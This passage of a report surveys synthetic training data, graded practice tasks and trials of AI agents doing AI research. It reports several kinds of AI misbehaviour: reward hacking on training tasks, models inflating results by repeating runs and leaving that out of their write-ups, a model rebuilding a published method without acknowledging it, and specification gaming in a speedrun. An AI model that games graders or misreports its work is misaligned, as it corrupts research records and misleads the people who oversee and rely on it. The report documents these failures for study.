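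Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared the two with ordinary web text. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rephrased text did no better than those trained on web text, but models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the training set was large. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%.

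Textbook-style text did worse. Used alone, it led to noticeably higher loss than web text, and in mixtures it helped only with larger training sets. The researchers saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but some textbook results resembled what theories of collapse predict. They tested only one generation of synthetic text, so the experiment can't show what would happen if later models were trained on these models' output.

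The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may have come from cleaning up bad pages, which a good filter could also have done.

Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger comparison. They started with web pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value, then had a small model rewrite pages from that collection in different formats. Models with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them original and half rewritten. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks:

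| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Highly rated web pages alone | 11.82 |
| The same, half rewritten as textbook-like passages of facts | 11.81 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |
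| DataComp-LM's filtered web pages alone | 13.77 |

Some rewriting formats did no better than the original pages, while others beat the best web collection in the study. Two of the six benchmark categories are mathematics and tables, so part of the gain from the mathematics and table formats may come from their resemblance to the tests.

The size of the model that did the rewriting mattered much less. Text rewritten by a model with 1 billion parameters gave a score of 15.31, compared with 14.76 for one with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues similarly found that an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote text better than a 3-billion one, but that a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one. Rephrasing therefore takes relatively little compute. These results are also slight evidence against the hope that stronger models will write ever better training text, although rewriting a web page probably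 uses little of what a strong model can do. Stronger models might still write better worked solutions to hard problems.

More synthetic text also brings diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* describes a method that combines ideas from several documents to produce new mathematical text. The gains from adding more of this text faded at around 300 billion tokens.

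Some of the largest gains reported for synthetic text depend on which dataset it is compared with. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports that its synthetic text trained an 8-billion-parameter model up to 7.7 times faster than RedPajama, an open collection of mostly web text. The speed-up over another synthetic dataset was 2.7-fold.

A speed-up helps a laboratory that is short of compute, but it doesn't show how much human text synthetic text can replace. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They kept the human text fixed at 200 million tokens and had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rewrite every document up to 32 times. A 300-million-parameter model trained on the mixture did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much human text. Further rewrites seemed unlikely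 to add much.

The saving rose to 1.64-fold when the researchers joined all the rewrites of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end. In another version, they split each document into pieces and inserted Llama's explanations of how each piece led to the next, which gave a 1.80-fold saving.

These savings are smaller than those from averaging models, but laboratories can combine both methods. A 1.80-fold saving would cover about eight months of growth at 2.4-fold a year.

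### Whether a model can add information to its own data

There is a theoretical objection to all of this. Let *W* be the world, *T* the human text that a model learns from, and *S* the synthetic text that it writes. If *S* depends on the world only through *T*, then

*I*(*W*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *T*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. This theorem is called the data processing inequality. It means that the synthetic text can't reveal more about the world than the human text already did, so a model that trains on its own writing should gain nothing.

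The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. A reader with unlimited time could derive every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, but mathematicians, whose time is limited, still learn something from a proof.

Dietterich, who had questioned Lenat's explanations of why AM stalled, distinguished two kinds of learning in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*. A program gains knowledge if learning changes what it could do with unlimited computing time. Otherwise, it only becomes faster at using what it already knows.

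One of Dietterich's examples is a program that decides whether it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with a general theory that lets it work out the answer for any two objects, but slowly. After analyzing an example, it derives a shortcut: multiply each object's volume by its density and check that the upper object weighs less. The program now answers much faster, but it could have given the same answers before. By contrast, when someone adds "Socrates is a man" to a database, the database gains a fact that it could not have computed from what it already contained.

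The data processing inequality rules out gaining knowledge about the world in this strict sense, but a system can still get faster, which can matter just as much in practice. AlphaGo Zero gained no knowledge by Dietterich's standard, since the rules of Go already determine the best moves, but no computer could have calculated those moves directly from the rules.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure what a learner with limited compute can learn from a dataset. They describe the dataset in two parts, a program that predicts it and whatever the program fails to predict. They consider only programs that run within a set time, and choose the one that makes the whole description shortest. The information in that program is the dataset's *epiplexity*, the structure that the learner can extract. Whatever the program fails to predict looks random to a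 learner with that much compute.

A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a model and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. With random digits, the loss never improves, so the area is zero. With a single repeated digit, the loss falls to its final value almost immediately, so the area is tiny. The area is large when the model keeps learning new patterns for a long time.

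By this measure, computation can create information. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how cells change on a grid. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell from these rules alone. An observer with limited computing power does better by learning which shapes tend to appear and how they move, even though the rules don't define any shapes. But Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for a particular task.

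A multiplication table is a good test of these ideas. A short program can print the product of every pair of three-digit numbers, which takes 810,000 lines. By traditional measures, the table contains hardly more information than the program.

A learner that knows multiplication only as repeated addition has to add 347 to itself 285 times to find 286 × 347. After training on the table, it might answer 99,242 at once. By Dietterich's standard it has gained no knowledge, but it has become far more useful. If it has only memorised the table, the benefit is limited to those 810,000 lines. If it has worked out a general method, such as long multiplication, it can also handle larger numbers.

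A model can also learn factoring from the table, because each line read backwards shows a number split into two factors. Factoring is usually harder than multiplying. Kim and colleagues suspect that their megadocs benefit from a similar effect. They got the best results by placing the original document after its rewrites, perhaps because recovering a detailed page from vaguer versions is harder than producing those versions.

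But no multiplication table, however large, can show how many crates are in a warehouse or whether a drug works. The table is reliable only because a correct procedure produced it. A language model writing it from memory would make mistakes, and a model trained on the result would learn them.

Experiments can help show whether synthetic text adds outside knowledge or just makes better use of the existing text. In one experiment from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 300-million-parameter model wrote text, and a new model of the same size and design trained on that text together with the original 200 million tokens. The new model did better than the first, even though no outside information was added. It roughly matched the predicted result for an infinitely large model trained on the original text alone.

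Kim and colleagues later found that this gain disappears when researchers average many models. The best possible loss was about 3.31 for ordinary models and 3.32 for models trained with their teachers' text. One would expect this if the synthetic text had only helped a single model get more out of the same data.

Rephrasing by Llama, by contrast, lowered the best possible loss by at least 0.12 even with many models. The obvious explanation is that Llama had been trained on vastly more than 200 million tokens and passed on some of what it had learned. Kim and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the gains were larger with a student model five times the size, and because in related work Llama improved on a factual task by training on its own rewrites. The second result is stronger evidence, since even the larger student had been trained on far less text than Llama. A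 direct test would use a rewriting model trained only on the student's own text, but 200 million tokens are too few to train one that can follow instructions, and the researchers lacked the resources to run the experiment with enough text.

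## Practice tasks and automatic checking as a source of new content

In reinforcement learning, a grader separates good attempts from bad ones, so a system can learn things that no person knew or wrote down. When a language model writes its own training text, nothing in the process checks whether the sentences are true.

### Self-play in Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example. For any board position, its neural network produced a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations. Looking ahead usually led to better choices than the network's first guess, so the search produced an improved set of move probabilities, π. The program played both sides to the end of the game, and the rules then fixed the true result, *z*.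 Training adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

together with a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term makes the network better at judging who is winning. The other term moves its first guesses towards the moves that the search preferred. A better network then makes the next search better.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some variations that professionals had not known.

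The rules of Go are enough to grade this practice because they determine the winner of every finished game, and a computer can play a game to the end without outside help. They also describe everything that can happen on the board, so skill gained in practice carries over to real games. Lenat pointed out in 1981 that few fields are like this.

Self-play also kept the difficulty at the right level. Zero always played an opponent as good as itself, so it won about half its games whether it was moving at random or playing better than any human. Tasks for language models don't automatically adjust to the model's skill, so someone has to find ones that are neither too easy nor too hard.

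### Checkable tasks for language models

The usual tasks for language models are mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. Each attempt's "advantage" is then

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

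If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failed attempt has one of about −0.38. Training makes the successful attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, all eight fail in 92% of groups.

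Where checking is easy, this kind of practice can multiply a small stock of human examples. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, according to David Silver and Rich Sutton's 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience".

### How little a grade reveals

A pass-or-fail grade contains very little information. If a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, the average information in a grade, measured in bits, is

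*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is never more than 1 bit, and it is much less when success is rare:

| Success rate | Average bits per attempt | Attempts needed for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 87,700 |

If only 1% of attempts succeed, each success provides 6.6 bits of information because it is surprising. Each failure provides about 0.014 bits because failure was almost certain.

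Text gives a model much more information to learn from than grades do. At the loss that the 2022 formula predicts for DeepMind's Chinchilla, each token of human text contains about 2.8 bits that the model did not predict. Ten thousand tokens therefore contain about 28,000 bits, while a grade for an attempt of the same length contains at most one. Most of the 28,000 bits are not worth learning, because they record things like which of two synonyms a writer happened to choose, but the rest still far outnumber the one bit in a grade.

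This helps explain why laboratories pretrain a model before giving it graded tasks. A model with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof, so almost all its grades would be zero and it would have little to learn from. In Go, even random play produces a winner, so a model can learn from its games without pretraining.

The calculation limits only what the grader adds, and the system can also work things out for itself. The results of Zero's 4.9 million games contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. Much of Zero's learning came from its searches, which worked out consequences of the rules that the network had not yet learned.

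More detailed grades also help. A grader that checks ten separate requirements can provide up to 10 bits of information per attempt, and the error message from a failed software test can provide more.

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

If grades only select among attempts a model can already make, training might make the model more reliable without teaching it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

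The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

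To see how this can happen, suppose the original model solves an easier problem in 20% of its attempts and a harder one in 2%. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time but has stopped trying the approach that worked on the harder one. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the easier one.

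Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The original model also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions improved at every number of attempts.

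If this result holds generally, pretraining on human text largely determines which problems a model can solve, and practice only makes the solutions easier to find. That would support the premise that content has to come from outside.

But later work suggests the limit can move. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the range of problems models could solve. In their own experiments, they used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's abilities. They then chose 20 problems near that edge, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this process three times.

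Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, so the gain doesn't show that practice alone is enough. But a few dozen worked solutions are very little content, and they let the model learn from problems it had always failed to solve before.

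The difference between sharpening an ability and adding one is also less clear than it sounds. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Suppose a proof needs 30 correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the proof about once in a billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the proof about 4% of the time. The practice only sharpened skills the model already had, but a proof that was effectively out of reach now takes about two dozen attempts on average.

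### Models that set their own tasks

Reinforcement learning also needs a supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model both write programming tasks and solve them. There were three kinds of task:

- work out what a given program outputs for a given input
- find an input that makes a given program produce a given output
- write a program that fits some examples of inputs and outputs

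Running the programs showed whether a task was valid and whether an answer was correct, so the researchers needed no human-written problems or answers. When the model wrote tasks, it received no reward for those it always or never solved. For other tasks, the reward was 1 minus its success rate, so a task it solved a quarter of the time gave a reward of 0.75. This reward is a rough substitute for Zero's evenly matched opponent.

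The resulting model did slightly better on a combined set of mathematics and programming tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. However, it had already been pretrained on a great deal of human code and text.

The reward also measures only how hard a task is for the model. A program that does tedious arithmetic may be hard to follow by hand, yet the model may learn very little from it. Useful skills that can't easily be turned into a small program will not come up at all. People who write tasks at least choose skills they think are worth having.

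### New mathematics in 2026

The strongest evidence that AI systems can produce new content comes from mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it was hard to tell without expert review whether the proofs were correct.

By August, a model could do much of the checking work as well. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results from an unreleased model on problems in areas such as geometry, coding theory and cryptography. The tokens used to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices. People used the same model to write up the arguments, and the model then translated each one into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

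On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore made progress on about 9% of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. An average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

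OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code, and the next day withdrew three that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker would have caught a mistake like this.

More famous results followed, starting in November with an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (2026) describes the proof as one of two developments that unsettled many people in the industry. In December, OpenAI posted six papers arguing that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which would disprove the smooth four-dimensional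 Poincaré conjecture. The papers argue that there are infinitely many such spaces, and Lean accepted the proof for one of them, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

Lean is among the best graders, but it only checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. Someone still has to check that the code states what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The statement in the code is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

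For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Lean has therefore not checked the main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it had.

Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. Lean's standard library, which experts check, still lacks some definitions that modern mathematics needs. To state the classification of finite simple groups, the company Axiom used about 5,600 lines of new definitions that an AI system wrote.

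This makes carefully written definitions valuable content in themselves. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warn that rushing to translate all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage. If the library contained bad definitions, later systems could practise on them and be scored as fully correct for proving the wrong things.

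At least in mathematics, these results contradict the premise that content must come from outside. Nobody had these proofs before, and a laboratory can train its next model on them. However, people supplied most of the questions, and a proof only shows what already follows from the axioms.

### Who makes environments and what they cost

Outside mathematics, people usually have to build both the task and the grader. In January 2026, Epoch AI published interviews by Barber and Denain with 18 people from AI laboratories and the companies that sell environments to them. A typical environment might be a copy of a travel website, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates. Another might be a spreadsheet program, with a grader that compares the model's table with a reference solution.

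Many specialised start-ups build environments. Older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too, partly because they can find many experts quickly. Laboratories also build their own, which keeps their training priorities secret. Some software companies work with laboratories on tasks that involve the companies' products.

| Item | Typical price |
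|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Compute for training on one task | About $2,400 |
| Contract with an environment company | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

An exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other laboratories. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. But that amount is small compared with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026. Laboratories would probably spend more on environments if they could easily get more good ones, and the interviews suggest they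 can't.

### Gamed graders and quality control

The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model told to fix a bug might look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the code that the builders forgot to remove. Builders usually have to revise a grader many times before it resists such tricks.

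Hard tasks need especially accurate graders. Suppose a model solves a task in 1% of its attempts, and the grader wrongly passes 2% of its failed attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, the grader passes 100 real solutions and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. If the model solved the task half the time, the same grader would pass far more real solutions, and only about 2% of the reinforced attempts would be wrong.

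Builders also have to set tasks at the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task when the success rate reaches about 70%. Each grade still provides 0.88 bits at 70%, far more than at 2%, but the model has less to learn from the task. The number of bits in a grade limits what the model can learn from it, but is a poor guide to which tasks are worth practising.

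The main obstacle to making more tasks was quality control. One founder said it was fairly easy to find experts, but not to manage them and check their work. Another interviewee wondered how to make sure that contractors weren't using a language model to write the tasks.

### How far models can build environments themselves

If models could build good environments, much of this shortage would disappear. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested this as a plausible route to self-improving AI systems. Models can write the code, but one lab researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to produce buggy copies of websites, which results in many useless environments.

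In the most relevant later test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Much like environments, evaluations consist of tasks and a way to score them. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

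METR probably wants more from an evaluation than a laboratory needs from one training task among thousands. A laboratory can generate many tasks and discard those that its current model always or never passes. This removes tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it doesn't show whether the remaining tasks teach anything useful or whether their graders are easy to fool. People still seem to be needed for those judgments.

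### Environments and knowledge engineering

Building environments is a lot like the work of the knowledge engineers who built MYCIN and PUFF. In both cases, engineers work with experts, run the system, find out what went wrong, fix it and run it again. The amount of work per item may not have changed much either. At $100 an hour, $200 to $2,000 per item pays for 2 to 20 hours of work. A rule for SACON took about 4 hours, and a rule for XCON took about a week.

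A laboratory gets more from each item, though. PUFF's specialist had to explain how to reach a diagnosis, and often left out conditions without noticing. An expert who writes a task only has to specify what counts as a correct result, and the model can work out how to reach it. The soybean study suggests that this is a big advantage, because the pathologists were better at recognising diseases than at explaining how they did it.

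A model can also learn skills from one task that help with others. Practice at fixing one program can make it better at fixing other programs, whereas a rule about lung disease helped PUFF only when that rule applied. This depends on the tasks sharing skills, which one interviewee considered an important feature of a good collection.

The comparison is less encouraging on upkeep. About half of XCON's rules changed every year because DEC's products changed. Practice tasks go out of date because the model masters them, so a laboratory needs harder tasks as its models improve, and fewer people can write those. MYCIN's experts always knew more about infections than the program did, but once a model is better than its experts, they can help only where a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce.

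### Fields without cheap graders

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between how well AI systems do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results also show a gap. In its original measurements, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months, but in the new tests models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

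Data from inside AI companies suggests that ordinary work is harder for models than benchmarks imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave a length 33 times what OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times what Google had found. A lack of graders is probably only part of the reason, since real work also depends on background knowledge that a benchmark task would provide.

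Grading can be hard because people disagree about what a good result is, as in philosophy, or because the result takes a long time to appear. Suppose a laboratory wants a million graded attempts. If each attempt needs a one-second software test and the laboratory can run 1,000 at once, grading takes about 17 minutes. If each attempt needs a day-long experiment and the laboratory has equipment for 100 at once, grading takes about 27 years.

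One way around this is to have another model grade the work. Will Brown, who leads applied research at Prime Intellect, a company that works on training environments, gave a talk on reinforcement learning without verifiable rewards. The methods include model judges, simulated tools, and rubrics, which are lists of specific things to check. A rubric for a business report might include checking whether its conclusions follow from its figures. A model judge works quickly, but it can reward only qualities it can recognise, and the model being trained tends to learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

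Skills learned on checkable tasks might also transfer to other work. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the three researchers behind OpenAI's system for mathematical olympiad problems chose general methods that could also apply to tasks that are hard to verify. But a founder who spoke to Barber and Denain found that practice on mathematics problems improved other abilities less than practice on other kinds of task did. The METR results suggest that any transfer by late 2026 has not closed the gap.

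Silver and Sutton argue in their 2025 essay that systems that learn from human judgments can't discover ideas that the judges fail to appreciate. They want AI agents to act in the world over long periods and learn from measurable consequences instead. A health assistant could learn from a person's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. A user would state the general goal, and the system would learn which combination of measurements best reflects it.

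Training AI tutors on their students' exam results would give AI systems a source of content that does not depend on what people have already written and that grows as more people use the tutors. However, a tutor could game this measure by raising results through teaching only old exam questions. Training would also have to wait for students to study and sit the exams, and automating the research would not shorten that wait.

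## What holds back AI systems that do AI research

An AI system that does AI research can get feedback faster than an AI tutor, which has to wait for students to sit exams. It can train a small model, measure the result within hours and try again. With enough chips, it can therefore produce much of the content it needs. Trials up to late 2026 give some idea of how well this works and what is missing when it fails.

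### What research uses besides ideas

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the research work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far current systems automate each one. Having ideas is only part of this work. Researchers also need at least five other things:

| Input | Example | Is it content? |
|---|---|---|
| Results of experiments | Whether a new optimizer still helps a model ten times larger | Yes |
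| Compute | The chips needed to find that out | No |
| Unpublished know-how | How much a score varies between identical training runs | Yes |
| Records of failures | Which data filters made a model worse, and under what conditions | Yes |
| Judgment | Whether a weak result deserves another test | Partly |

Know-how is the modern counterpart of the heuristics that knowledge engineers tried to get from experts. Some of it is in a laboratory's code and logs, where an AI system can read it, and some is only in people's heads. Records of failures are scarce outside laboratories because researchers mostly publish what worked.

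Judgment is the hardest to classify. If a model could learn it from detailed records of past projects but nobody has kept such records, models lack judgment because they lack content. If the records exist but current training methods can't teach judgment from them, a new method is missing.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, SDPO, is used after pretraining and has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each started from a strong older method and had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

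On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the older method. But it made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. Both models acknowledged this inflation in their working notes, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If a laboratory added such reports to its records, it would be adding false content, and people would have to check everything before anyone could build on it.

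Lacking the idea behind SDPO does not seem to fully explain why the models failed to match it. Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably been trained on text about SDPO, and they fell short too. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when given the text of the paper.

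Knowing the idea was not enough. Someone who knows that a method works will usually take a bad result as a sign of a bug and keep looking for it, but Fable 5.1 stopped too soon. It may have shown poor judgment, or it may have lacked the practical details that papers leave out. A shortage of training data seems a less likely explanation, since SDPO improves a model by using its own mistakes. However, the trial covers only one invention, and others might depend more on data.

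### Answering an open research question

Many research questions have no score to judge an answer by, whereas a new training method does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two such questions, taken from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and one or more of the paper's authors graded its work.

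The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, a separate budget for GPUs and full access to the web. Before the trial, 9 of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. But the authors gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

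At first, the agents had enough ideas, and the authors thought these early hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own. But the agents abandoned them too quickly. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and, after small tests, rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

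Both experts criticised the agents for relying on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. Better data was available, which suggests that the problem was not a shortage of content. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it found and used a real dataset of the right kind. Its paper still had no new contribution, and it had spent its $3,000 with almost 100 hours left.

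The agents also had plenty of criticism to learn from. In fifteen rounds of the agents' own reviews, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In both main runs, they left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They mainly lacked judgment, though some of the researchers prefer to call the failure a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

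Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise good research, laboratories could use them as graders to train agents to produce it. But both papers in the trial were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To check the graders, a laboratory would need many projects with trustworthy human scores. Each project in the trial required an unpublished paper and a careful review by someone who had spent months on the question. So good content for practising research judgment is scarce for now.

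The trial was small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the team had previously argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, which they disclose as a possible source of bias. Even so, the scores were so low that harsh grading is unlikely to have changed the result.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes another system whose agents chose their own questions, and which produced five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as something that might suit a workshop but not a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. In development runs, the kind of research the agents chose depended heavily on the one or two sentences describing the area, which suggests that they had little ability to judge for themselves what was worth studying.

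### Tasks with a clear score

AI systems have done much better where a computer can score every attempt. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. According to Whitfill and Wu, AlphaEvolve's discoveries reduced the training time of language models by 1%, a compute multiplier of about 1.01. Halving the training time would take 69 such improvements. But a system that finds small improvements with few resources may find many of them, and Hanson thought that most innovation came from many small improvements.

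A newer system, TTT-Discover, beat the best human versions of a piece of GPU code used in AlphaFold by more than 15%. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that the engineers who set the task said the system's strategy was like that of the best human entries "but executed better".

The most detailed comparison of models is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error in as few steps as possible. The AI systems had no internet access and started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The best human recipe took 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%.

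None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, and they differed mainly in how they handled evidence. Weaker models dismissed a whole family of ideas after a single bad run, which was sometimes caused by their own bugs. Stronger ones repeated tests that gave borderline results and retried failed ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set one of its records by returning to a setting that had not helped earlier. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that had each made results worse and found some that helped when combined.

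Records of failed tests are harder to use than they seem, because each result applies to the recipe used in that test. A bare list of ideas that did not work could put researchers off ideas that would work now. A laboratory's records are much more valuable if they include the exact conditions of each test.

The speedrun also shows that AI systems can use a few small experiments to work out some know-how that a person might otherwise have had to pass on. Prime Intellect had told the models roughly how much results vary by chance, but its figure was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the models measured the variation instead of trusting the figure. In 42, they also discovered that the same recipe with the same random seed gives slightly different results each time, because of how GPUs work. Several then used this to design more sensitive tests.

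Fable 5 succeeded in the speedrun but failed in Epoch AI's trial. Both tasks had a numerical score, so a clear score can't fully explain the different results. In the speedrun, a model can get close to the record by combining many known improvements, and the benefit of each one shows up in a test that takes fairly little compute. Epoch AI's task required one larger step that the model had not seen before.

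A clear score also encourages cheating. According to the title of *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable has the best result both at training an image classifier as quickly as possible and at exploiting loopholes in that task.

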